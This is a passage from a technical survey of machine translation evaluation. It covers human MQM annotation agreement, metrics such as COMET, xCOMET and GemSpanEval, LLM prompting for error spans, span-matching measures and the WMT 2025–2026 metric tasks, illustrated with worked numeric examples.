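| Alpha for which translation is better, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | n/a |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | n/a |
| Pairs tied, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
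| Pairs tied, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

The "shared errors" rows cover cases where an annotator marked an error in one translation and the other translation contained the same words. Under ordinary MQM, Chinese–English annotators marked those words in both translations only about a quarter of the time. This inconsistency makes translations of equal quality look different, which may be why ordinary MQM produced so few ties.

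Side-by-side display also improved consistency between systems that had not appeared together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. Song and colleagues think comparing translations may sharpen annotators' general standards. But the ordinary MQM annotations date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so the annotators may also have gained experience in between. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an annotator can copy a wrong mark from one translation to the next.

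Comparing the last two columns shows whether marking errors makes preferences more reliable, since the display is the same in both. Marking raised alpha substantially for English–German, from 0.240 to 0.359, but the gain for Chinese–English was tiny. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marking would cost about a third less than ordinary MQM. It also ordered the systems within each pair as MQM did, except for two English–German systems whose difference was not significant on that measure.

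Shorter texts also seem to make agreement easier. In side-by-side MQM, alpha for Chinese–English was 0.32 on the shortest third of segments and 0.17 on the longest third.

### Error, strictness and legitimate disagreement

Low agreement can have three different causes. One is annotator error, such as overlooking a mistake or marking a correct phrase. The inconsistent marks in Song and colleagues' study are good evidence of this, because an annotator who objects to a phrase in one translation should normally object to it in another. Differences in context could justify some of the inconsistencies, but probably not three-quarters of them. Second passes and side-by-side display both help reduce these errors.

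Annotators also differ in strictness. Riley and colleagues looked through the annotations in their 2024 study of replicable rankings and suspected that scores differed mainly because some annotators were harsher than others, since annotators may disagree about whether an error is minor or major. *Beyond Prompts* offers some evidence for this. An expert marked 65% of the major errors in other experts' annotations, but gave only 54% a severity of at least 3 out of 5. The expert had found the other 11% but considered them slight. Standardising scores or having one annotator judge every system can correct for strictness, but neither fixes the individual severity labels.

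The third cause is legitimate disagreement. One German translator might use the formal "Sie" in an advertisement where another would use the informal "du". A client's style guide could settle this, but without one neither translator is wrong. Adding annotators would show how many readers mind the choice, but it wouldn't determine which choice is correct. MQM's neutral severity and the lowest grade in RATE let annotators record such doubts without calling them real errors.

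The re-annotation study gives a rough idea of how often professionals disagree about a mark. They deleted 10% to 11% of their own marks but 21% to 25% of a colleague's, a gap of 11 to 14 percentage points. The gap reflects differences in both strictness and taste. It may overstate disagreement if annotators recognised and defended their own marks, or understate it if some accepted whatever was on the screen.

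### How averaging helps

Annotators who disagree about single segments can still rank systems reliably. Suppose system A's translations really deserve 2.0 penalty points on average and system B's deserve 2.5. On any one segment, the difference between their scores varies randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5, because annotators make mistakes and some segments suit one system better. Averaging over n segments divides that standard deviation by the square root of n. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chances of ranking A ahead of B are:

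| Segments | Standard deviation of the average difference | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 54% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 98% |

A single segment gives the right answer barely more often than a coin toss, while 400 segments give it almost every time. Riley and colleagues' 2024 data show the same effect. They compared two annotators' system rankings, first on single documents and then on all the documents both had judged. Average Kendall's tau rose from 0.40 to 0.69 for English–German and from 0.29 to 0.85 for English–Chinese. The rise may be larger for English–Chinese partly because the scores were averaged over more documents. Its annotator pairs shared about 90, compared with roughly 25 to 50 for English–German.

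Averaging scores over many segments removes only random variation. If system B's translations go to stricter annotators than system A's, adding segments will make a biased difference between their scores look more certain.

### Training on single judgments

A metric or reward model learns from individual judgments, so it benefits less from averaging than a ranking study does. A ranking study combines hundreds of judgments to decide which system is better, while each training example is different and often has only one label. The model can still average over similar examples, so random labeling mistakes on common errors partly cancel out. For an unusual error, it may see only one or two labels, with no others to correct them if they are wrong.

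Missed errors are a bigger problem because they all lower the error count. Suppose annotators mark a certain kind of error only 40% of the time. If system A makes 100 such errors and system B makes 200, the annotators will mark about 40 and 80, which still ranks the systems correctly. But a metric trained on those annotations learns that this kind of error usually goes unmarked. If it marks only text that an annotator would mark more than half the time, it will never mark this kind of error. More data of the same kind would only make its estimate of 40% more precise. Combining the marks of two independent annotators would help, since at least one of them would mark the error 64% of the time, but it would also combine their false alarms.

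*Beyond Prompts* tested the effect of annotation quality by putting annotated examples in GPT-5.2's prompt. Without examples, the model's span F1 against the experts was 0.393. Examples from WMT's sparse annotations lowered it to 0.370, even though experts had converted them to the RATE format. Two examples whose annotations several experts had discussed until they agreed raised it to 0.448. The model was evidently sensitive to annotation quality, though learning from a prompt differs from training, and a handful of examples is too few for their faults to average out.

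## Training a metric to mark errors

A developer who changes a translation system every week can't hire annotators each time, so most everyday evaluation relies on learned metrics, which are models trained on past human judgments. Earlier metrics predict a single score. Newer ones also mark errors, which gives the developer more information but doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate.

### Metrics that output one number

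Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe a metric from Unbabel that many later ones build on. It starts from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on text in many languages. An encoder turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. COMET encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately and averages the word vectors of each text, which gives three vectors: s, h (for the translation) and r. It then builds one long list from them:

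[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The last four parts show how the translation's vector differs from the other two. A small network turns the list into a score, and training adjusts the network and the encoder to minimise the squared difference between the predicted score and the human score.

Rei and colleagues trained one version of their metric on 173,000 translations, each scored by how much a person had to edit it, and another on the MQM scores of 12,000 customer-support messages. They trained a third on pairwise comparisons derived from WMT's DA scores, moving the better translation's vector closer to the source and the reference than the worse one's. Across eight language pairs from WMT 2019, all with English as the source, the average Kendall's tau was 0.50 for the editing version, 0.52 for the MQM version and 0.59 for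 the comparison version, compared with 0.36 for BLEU. The comparison version had an advantage because the test used the same kind of comparisons. The MQM result is more striking because that version had only 7% as much training data as the editing version.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents two Google metrics, one that scores translations and one that marks error spans. MetricX-25, the score metric, uses Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, converted from a text generator into an encoder. The aim was to train it on both DA scores, which are plentiful but noisy, and MQM scores, which are better but cover few languages.

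Training starts with standardised DA scores from 2015 to 2023. The second stage uses equal amounts of raw DA scores and MQM scores, and a label in the input indicates which kind the model should predict. Juraska and colleagues label the DA scores "ESA", because both protocols use a scale from 0 to 100. They also convert the DA scores to the MQM scale, so that the model has to learn only one scale. The table compares this recipe with simpler ones on WMT 2024 data. Accuracy is the metric's pairwise ranking agreement with people, as a percentage.

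| Training data | Accuracy, three MQM language pairs | Accuracy, nine ESA language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DA only | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| MQM only | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| DA and MQM mixed | 59.9 | 54.9 |
| DA, then MQM | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| DA, then DA and MQM mixed | 61.1 | 55.1 |

Juraska and colleagues found that starting with DA scores and then adding MQM scores helped more than mixing the two from the start. They trained each version only once, so the smallest differences mean little.

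### How xCOMET works

A metric like COMET might score the filter sentence at 0.7 without showing that "on" is the problem. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2024) added error marking to the same design in *xCOMET*. They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model (XL) and a 10.7-billion-parameter one (XXL). Both score the translation and give each token (a word or part of a word) a severity label of OK, minor, major or critical.

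COMET encodes its three texts separately, but xCOMET encodes the translation together with the text it is compared to. The vector for "on" in the translation can therefore reflect the "off" in the reference. A small network predicts the score from the vector of a marker at the start of the input. A second, simpler network predicts each token's label from that token's vector. The two networks share the encoder but are otherwise unconnected.

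The model processes each translation three times, once with the source, once with the reference and once with both. For each of these inputs, the training loss is:

score loss = (human score − predicted score)²

label loss = −(1/n) × Σ [weight of correct label × ln(probability given to correct label)]

loss = (1 − λ) × score loss + λ × label loss

Here n is the number of tokens, and λ sets how much the labels matter compared with the score. The total loss is the sum over the three inputs. Most tokens are correct, so without the weights a model could get a low loss by labelling everything OK. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) list the weights in the *xCOMET* preprint as 0.08 for OK, 0.486 for minor, 0.505 for major and 0.533 for critical.

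### One sentence through the model

If each word in the earlier example, "Switch the device on before you changes the filter .", counts as one token, the full stop and the space before it form a tenth. The annotator marked "on" as a major error and "changes" and the full stop as minor errors. To get the human score, xCOMET converts the penalty points to a scale from 0 to 1. It deducts 5 points for a major error and a full point for every minor error, including punctuation, so the penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the score is (25 − 7) / 25 = 0.72.

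Suppose that early in training the model predicts a score of 0.90 and gives the correct labels these probabilities:

| Token | Correct label | Probability | Weight | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | Major | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.813 |
| "changes" | Minor | 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.337 |
| Full stop | Minor | 0.40 | 0.486 | 0.445 |
| Other seven tokens | OK | 0.95 each | 0.08 | 0.029 in total |

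The contributions add up to 1.624, so the label loss is 0.162. Half of it comes from "on". The score loss is (0.72 − 0.90)² = 0.032. The label loss makes up almost all of the total loss when λ is 0.983, but the score loss makes up over three-quarters of it when λ is 0.055.

After training, the model averages the label probabilities from its three passes. It might give "on" a 35% chance of being a major error with only the source, 75% with only the reference and 70% with both. The average is 60%, which makes major the most likely label. Neighbouring tokens with error labels join into one span, which takes the most severe label among them, so two separate errors side by side count as one.

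Suppose the model marks "on" as major and "changes" as minor but misses the full stop. The penalty is 6, and the score from the spans is (25 − 6) / 25 = 0.76. The final score combines this with the three predicted scores:

final score = 1/9 × source + 1/3 × reference + 1/3 × both + 2/9 × spans

If the predicted scores are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.74, the final score is 0.74.

### Training stages and synthetic errors

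Guerreiro and colleagues changed λ and the data from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Training data | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million DA scores, 36 language pairs | 0 |
| 2 | 194,000 translations with error marks, 14 language pairs | 0.983 |
| 3 | About 25,000 translations from the 2021 expert study, plus synthetic errors | 0.055 |

The first stage uses plentiful data to train the metric to score translations, and the second trains it to mark errors. The third stage uses data with three annotations per translation to restore some of the scoring ability that the second may have weakened. In the XL model, the third stage raised Kendall's tau from 0.395 to 0.421 on WMT 2022 news and lowered character F1 slightly, from 0.275 to 0.269.

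Critical errors make up only about 1% of the errors in WMT's annotations, so a model would hardly learn to recognise them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore made 16,000 bad translations. In some, they replaced the translation with a random sentence or with a different one on a similar subject. In others, they repeated a phrase of two to four words up to ten times, as in "the situation on the island the island the island". They labelled all these translations critical and gave them a score of 0. The training set also includes 22,000 examples from DEMETR, a collection of deliberately damaged translations.

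Given a real hallucination (output unrelated to the source or stuck in a loop) and another German–English translation, the XXL version of xCOMET scored the hallucination lower 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the earlier COMET-22. Training on synthetic errors may have helped, but xCOMET is also much larger than COMET-22, and Guerreiro and colleagues didn't train a version without the synthetic errors.

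The span formula handles these cases badly. In one example, a German sentence recommending that guests book something along with their room was translated as praise for friendly hotel staff. The model correctly marked the whole output as one critical error. But the formula subtracts 10 points for a critical error of any length, so it gives this useless translation a score of 0.6. Only the three directly predicted scores can lower the final score.

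### Prompting a model to list errors

A language model can also list errors as text, as does GEMBA, the GPT-4 system behind pre-filled ESA. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) describes its prompt, which includes three fixed worked examples and needs no other training data. A later version combines the scores from ten runs of the prompt, which is more reliable but costs far more.

Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, developed a similar prompt, AutoMQM, and tested it on two of Google's PaLM-2 models, Bison and the larger Unicorn. The model lists each error with its severity and category, and a program adds up the penalties using roughly the usual MQM weights. Without worked examples, the models' lists were uninformative or hard to parse. Performance improved as examples were added, up to four, and then levelled off.

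Fernandes and colleagues also asked the same models for a score from 0 to 100 without a list of errors. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and MQM scores for single segments.

| Model | Reference | English–German: score only | English–German: AutoMQM | Chinese–English: score only | Chinese–English: AutoMQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison | Yes | 0.394 | 0.369 | 0.322 | 0.355 |
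| Unicorn | Yes | 0.401 | 0.432 | 0.349 | 0.442 |
| Bison | No | 0.355 | 0.297 | 0.299 | 0.331 |
| Unicorn | No | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.252 | 0.429 |

Listing errors helped Unicorn every time, but it helped Bison only for Chinese–English. The comparison slightly favours AutoMQM, because Fernandes and colleagues report its results with the example sets that worked best. Most sets came within 0.05 of the best, so choosing the best sets could explain Unicorn's smallest gain but not its larger ones.

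Marking errors may help partly because it avoids a weakness in how language models give scores. When asked for a number, the PaLM models nearly always chose from a few values, such as 0, 50, 90 and 95. Worked examples made little difference to accuracy, and the models tended to repeat the scores in them. One model that had never answered 79 did so often after seeing an example with that score. Adding up errors gave a wider range of scores, much closer to the range in the human data.

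Unicorn's error lists were less precise. Its error spans averaged about five words, while the annotators' averaged about two. It caught most of the words in major errors partly by marking a lot of text.

Several 2026 systems change the prompt. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reduces the error categories to MQM's main ones plus omission. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) adapts the prompt to each translation. Small trained classifiers predict which categories the translation needs and how much detail to give, and the prompt includes only the matching descriptions. *FACET*, the WMT 2026 entry that adds up severity grades, runs three prompts on GPT-4.1 mini and merges the errors they find. It derives its spans, score and error-free label from the merged list, so a translation with a perfect score never has a marked error that counts against it.

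### Fine-tuning a model to write errors

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples of the task. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023) describes a fine-tuned version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. The model compares a translation with a reference and writes each error's location, type and severity, along with an explanation. Human data in this form is scarce, so GPT-4 generated the training examples. The developers then ran the model on real machine output, had GPT-4 check its reports for failures, and trained it again on the explanations that best matched human judgment. Training this way may pass GPT-4's mistakes on to the model.

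Juraska and colleagues made GemSpanEval, Google's companion to MetricX-25, by fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on human MQM annotations from WMT 2020 to 2023. Each example appeared once with the reference and once without. GemSpanEval outputs a structured list of errors with the text, severity and category of each. The table gives character F1, as a percentage, on WMT 2024 data for two systems, both of which were given the reference.

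| System | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 25.4 | 11.0 | 24.9 | 20.5 |
| GemSpanEval | 21.8 | 13.7 | 25.3 | 20.3 |

On average, GemSpanEval only matched xCOMET, a metric less than half its size, though it also supplies error categories, which xCOMET doesn't. Gemma 3 without fine-tuning scored 28.4 on Japanese–Chinese, better than either. Juraska and colleagues suggest that annotators' habits vary so much between years and languages that learning from earlier annotators can hurt performance. They also trained a version on the English–German and Japanese–Chinese test annotations. Even after nearly two passes through the training data, it scored only 37.1 on Japanese–Chinese. Such a low score on marks it had trained on suggests that many of them follow no pattern a model can easily learn.

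Another approach is to train a model to reason before it lists errors. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) reports that this training improved error detection for most error types in English–German. The paper compares the model before and after training, so the gain could come from practice at the task as much as from better reasoning.

### Getting the positions right

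A model that lists errors as text has to show where each one is, and language models are bad at counting characters. In the filter sentence, "on" occupies characters 19 and 20. If a model answers 17 and 18, it marks the last letter of "device" and a space. Small miscounts matter because error spans are short. In the WMT 2024 sample used in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), half the spans are nine characters or shorter. xCOMET avoids the problem by labelling tokens directly.

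The usual fix, as in the study by Almaghout and colleagues, is to search the translation for the words the model quotes. This fails if the model quotes something that isn't there. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted small open models for error marks and threw out invented quotations, along with errors listed twice under different severities. For Czech–German, this removed 50% of the marks from a Qwen3 model but only 7% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3's character F1 rose from 7.4 to 10.0, so most of the removed marks were probably worthless.

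Quoting an error also fails when the quoted words appear more than once. If the error were the second "the" in the filter sentence, a search would find the first. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated spans as fairly rare in practice and uses an artificial task to study them. But Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the error spans in WMT's 2024 English–German data weren't unique, often because they were punctuation marks or short common words. They trained GemSpanEval to extend such quotations with neighbouring words until they were unique, as in "changes the filter". This raised F1 by only 0.08 points, because the repeated spans are short and contain few of the marked characters. The added words would be more useful to a translator who wants to know which comma is wrong.

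In a third format, the model copies the whole translation and puts numbered tags around each error. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of errors in translations into Chinese languages, uses this method. A program can read the exact positions from the tags, even when the marked words appear more than once. But the output is longer, and the positions are reliable only if the model copies the translation without changes.

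Some errors have no single position in any of these formats. If a translation uses two names for the same person, the error is the mismatch between them. *FACET* leaves such errors out of its span output when it can't assign them one position.

### Does marking errors improve the score?

Guerreiro and colleagues trained versions of xCOMET-XL on scores alone and on labels alone, which lets readers see what the error marks contributed. They tested these versions on WMT 2022 news.

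| Version | Kendall's tau | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores only | 0.414 | n/a |
| Trained on labels only after stage 1, score from spans | 0.379 | 0.285 |
| Full xCOMET, three predicted scores | 0.408 | 0.269 |
| Full xCOMET, score from spans | 0.402 | 0.269 |
| Full xCOMET, all four scores combined | 0.421 | 0.269 |

The full model beat the score-only one by 0.007, but its three predicted scores did slightly worse than the score-only model's (0.408 against 0.414), so learning to label errors didn't improve them. The gain came from adding the span score to these three and tuning the weights. With equal weights, tau was 0.416, almost the same as the score-only model's. The MQM data made a much bigger difference. Training on it, even only as scores, raised tau from 0.386 after the first stage to 0.414.

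For trained metrics, then, error marks mainly add an explanation, and that explanation is only partly tied to the score. The span score correlates at 0.82 with the score that the XXL model predicts from the source and reference together, but separate networks produce the two, so the model can give a low score and mark no errors.

By contrast, prompting Unicorn to list errors first substantially improved its scores, but fine-tuning on human scores usually helped more. With a reference, Unicorn fine-tuned to predict DA scores reached a correlation of 0.508 for English–German, well above AutoMQM's 0.432, but was slightly behind for Chinese–English (0.412 against 0.442). In both language pairs, the smaller Bison gained more from fine-tuning than from listing errors.

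Error information may help more when training data is scarce. Sindhujan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with rewards based on both DA scores and information about errors. On English–Malayalam, these models predicted translation quality better than larger language models and leading encoder metrics. Those systems differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the error information contributed.

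A metric can also score systems well while marking errors badly. On WMT 2025 data, the Qwen3 model that Guttmann and colleagues tested ranked systems much as people did, with an average accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25. But Qwen3's error marks had a character F1 of 10% or less with human marks in all three language pairs, while two people's marks agreed at 30% to 37%. The model was prompted to give the score directly, so mistakes in its marks didn't necessarily affect the score.

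A score is enough for some uses, such as deciding which translations need a human check. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes a WMT 2026 entry meant for such uses, which uses very little compute. It predicts scores and picks out error-free segments but marks no spans. By default, the WMT organisers turn an entry's error spans into a score and its scores into error-free labels, but they have no way to turn a score into spans.

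## Testing whether a metric finds the right errors

WMT tests metrics every year by comparing their output with human annotations of the same translations. Ranking systems, ranking translations of one segment, and marking errors each need a different measure of agreement, and the choice of measure can change which metric ranks first.

### Measures for scores

Plain pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. It treats a narrow lead and an overwhelming one alike. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT now uses at system level, also considers how certain each lead is. For systems A and B, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value. A value near 0 means that A is almost certainly better, a value near 1 means that B is, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value, and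 the metric earns:

credit = 1 − |p from people − p from the metric|

Suppose the human scores give a p-value of 0.03, clearly favoring A. A metric with a p-value of 0.10 gets 0.93, while one with 0.48 gets only 0.55, although both rank A first. If the human scores give 0.45 and the metric's give 0.55, the two disagree about the order, but the metric still gets 0.90 because neither set of scores shows much difference between the systems. The final figure is the average over all pairs of systems, and random scoring gets about 0.5.

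At segment level, WMT uses the pairwise ranking agreement described earlier, which gives credit for matching ties, and compares only translations of the same source. A metric that scores to several decimal places almost never produces a tie, so WMT adds tie calibration. It counts scores closer together than some threshold as tied, and chooses the threshold for each metric that maximizes its accuracy. For example, people might give three translations penalties of 0, 0 and 5, and a metric might score them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.60. Without a threshold, the metric agrees with people on two of the three pairs. With a threshold of 0.02, it agrees on all three. Calibration can't help a metric that produces too many ties, because no threshold separates two translations with identical scores.

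### Scores at WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. Fourteen pairs had two ESA annotations per translation, and the other two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, had MQM annotations. The table shows selected results for the 14 pairs that had reference translations.

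| Metric | How it works | Systems: soft pairwise accuracy | Segments: tie-calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted for a score, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, prompted with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted for a score, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word vectors with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
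| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | Scores the source alone | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Large language models ranked systems best, but on single segments they scored below the older metrics YiSi-1 (2019) and chrF (2015). The last row, Sentinel-src, is a control that ignores the translation, so it ties every pair, and its 0.193 should be the share of pairs that annotators tied.

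The segment-level result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. TASER-Ref was within 0.01 of YiSi-1, while TASER without a reference scored 0.499, so much of the gap seems to come from access to the reference. Language models also tend to repeat a few round numbers, which would produce ties that calibration can't undo and may partly explain Claude 4's 0.352.

The poor performance of trained metrics is harder to explain. Lavie and colleagues point to harder and longer source texts, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned on metrics like COMET. Without those systems, COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose to 0.770, still below YiSi-1's 0.789.

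YiSi-1 and chrF depend heavily on good references. In three language pairs, people ranked the reference below many machine translations. The two metrics' system-level accuracy was about 0.15 lower in those pairs than in pairs where the reference ranked first, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower.

A difference between two systems can also be statistically significant on a metric but not in human scores. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points was usually enough for significance on BLEU, but the lead had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that the human scores would also differ significantly.

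### Error spans at WMT 2025

WMT scored error spans with character F1, pooling the characters from all segments in a language pair. The main entries averaged between 9.1% and 13.5%, and the xCOMET baselines about 12%. Lavie and colleagues scored the second human annotation against the first and reported an average of 47.5%. That figure appears to be a mistake, because their results for the 14 language pairs average 40.0%.

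The average also combines very different values, from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai. People often rejected whole segments in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, and the table lists these four language pairs separately. GemSpanEval had the highest average of the automatic entries.

| Language pairs | GemSpanEval | Second human annotation |
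|---|---|---|
| Four with many rejected segments | 20.2% | 72.2% |
| Other ten | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| All 14 | 13.0% | 40.0% |

When two people both mark an entire paragraph as an error, they agree on hundreds of characters, but this is weak evidence that they would find the same mistranslated word. In the other ten pairs, people still did much better than GemSpanEval, but the gap was 17 points, compared with 34 in the reported averages.

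Lavie and colleagues also calculated F1 for each segment and averaged the results, which changed the order of the entries. On the pooled measure, AIP, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 11.6%, behind GemSpanEval at 13.5%. On the averaged measure, AIP scored 30.3% and GemSpanEval still scored 13.5%.

### How the measure picks the winner

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, investigated reversals like this one. They compared three ways of matching a metric's spans to the human ones:

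- Exact match requires the same first and last character.
- Partial overlap gives full credit for any overlap, like the span-overlap F1 described earlier.
- Partial overlap with partial credit, or mpp, accepts the same matches but gives credit for the proportion of characters that overlap.

All three pair each predicted span with at most one human span. Under mpp, precision for a matched pair is the overlap divided by the predicted span's length, and recall is the overlap divided by the human span's length. Overall precision averages over all predicted spans and overall recall over all human spans, with unmatched spans counting as 0. Each span therefore has equal weight in these averages, whether it covers two letters or a whole clause.

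Suppose a metric checks translations of three sentences from a manual. In the originals, the device should be off, the filter needs cold water, and the filter should dry for two hours.

| Translation | Human mark | Metric's mark | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Switch the device on." | "on" (2 characters) | None | 0 |
| "Clean the filter with cold fire." | "fire" (4) | The whole sentence (32) | 4 |
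| "Let the filter dry for two long weeks." | "long weeks" (10) | "weeks" (5) | 5 |

The metric missed one error, marked far too much for another and found half of the third. Ignoring severity, it gets these results:

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0/2 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pooled characters, as at WMT 2025 | 9/37 = 0.24 | 9/16 = 0.56 | 0.34 |
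| mpp | (0.125 + 1)/2 = 0.56 | (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50 | 0.53 |

The same three predictions score anywhere from 0 to 0.80. Partial overlap does not penalize the over-long span, but that span accounts for 32 of the 37 marked characters in the pooled character count.

These figures pool the spans from all three sentences, which is called micro-averaging. Macro-averaging instead calculates F1 for each sentence and takes the mean. Here mpp gives 0 for the first sentence, 0.22 for the second and 0.67 for the third, an average of 0.30. If we add a fourth sentence with no errors, and the metric marks nothing in it, the macro-average rises to 0.47 because two empty annotations count as perfect agreement. The micro-average stays at 0.53 because the new sentence contains no spans.

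Suppose a metric gets an F1 of 1 for every translation in which neither it nor the annotators marked an error. It can then score well by marking nothing if many translations have no marked errors. In WMT's 2024 English–Spanish data, 77% of translations had none, so a metric that never marked anything would get a macro-averaged F1 of 0.77.

No one knows the true ranking of error-marking metrics, so Perrella and colleagues tested the measures used to score them by deliberately making metrics worse. They prompted four language models to mark errors in WMT data from 2022 to 2024, then altered their marks. Stretching every span in both directions raised scores under partial overlap and lowered them under exact match and mpp. Randomly deleting marks raised scores under macro-averaging and lowered them under micro-averaging. They recommend mpp with micro-averaging, the only combination that penalised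 both changes without giving near misses a score of zero.

The choice greatly affects how real systems rank. The table shows where four of 13 systems ranked on the two WMT 2025 language pairs with MQM annotations.

| System | Exact match, micro | Partial overlap, micro | WMT 2025 characters, micro | mpp, micro | mpp, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AIP, second entry | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
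| xCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA's GPT-4.1 version had an mpp recall of under 6% against human-marked errors, yet it ranked first under macro-averaging because it marked so little. The results also cast some doubt on earlier comparisons of human annotators. *Beyond Prompts*, for example, counted any overlap as a match, which favours annotators who highlight long stretches of text.

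The damage tests are good evidence against the measures that failed them, but they don't show that mpp is the best measure for every purpose. If a metric splits one human-marked error into two adjacent ones, mpp counts one of them as a false alarm. This suits MQM, where the number of errors determines the score, but a translator who only wants to find the problem might not mind the split.

### How far metrics are behind people

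Perrella and colleagues then used mpp to compare language models with people on older MQM data, in which three annotators had marked each translation. They treated one annotation as the standard and scored the other two against it.

| Data | F1 of the two other annotations | Best F1 of four language models |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 (Qwen3 235B) |
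| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The gap is at most 12.5 points, and it almost disappears for two of the datasets. Almaghout and colleagues found a similarly small gap with character F1 on the 2023 data.

Several differences from the 2025 test could account for this. Whole paragraphs in the wrong language had inflated human agreement in 2025. The second ESA annotation may have come from the same person as the first, since WMT didn't guarantee different annotators, and people agree more with themselves than with others. ESA annotators also leave many errors unmarked, so a real error found by a metric can count as a false alarm. The WMT 2025 entries averaged 21.6% precision against MQM annotations and 10.2% against ESA ones, although the languages differed too. The models were also different,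 since neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the prompted Qwen3 was entered in the 2025 span task. The evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

People kept a small lead over metrics on this test, although Proietti and colleagues had found that metrics matched or beat people on scores for the same data. Perrella and colleagues suggest that some of a metric's mistakes don't show up in its scores. In "Switch the device on before you changes the filter .", for example, a metric could miss the error "on", mark "device" as a major error instead, and still give exactly the right penalty.

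### The 2026 tasks

WMT (2026) adopted mpp with micro-averaging for its span task and added weights of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. Missing a minor error therefore counts a quarter as much as missing a major one, and a match with the wrong severity gets partial credit. Participants report omissions separately.

In a new task, metrics predict only whether a segment is free of errors, without using a reference translation. A company needs to know this before publishing a translation unchecked. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors. Requiring both is sensible, because ESA annotators often lower the score for an error without marking it.

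Plain accuracy would be misleading if one answer were much more common than the other, so WMT uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

True positives (TP) are error-free segments that the metric passes, and true negatives (TN) are faulty segments that it rejects. False positives (FP) are faulty segments that it passes, and false negatives (FN) are error-free segments that it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 segments are error-free. A metric that rejects everything is 80% accurate, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 by convention. A metric that passes 15 of the error-free segments and 10 of the faulty ones is only slightly more accurate, at 85%, but its MCC is (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 0.58.

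A metric that produces scores needs a cut-off for "error-free", and the best cut-off on old data may not suit the new contrastive annotations. *Pterodactyl* describes a way to reduce this risk by looking for a prompt whose MCC stays high over a wide range of cut-offs, even if another prompt has a higher peak. Its developers chose GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

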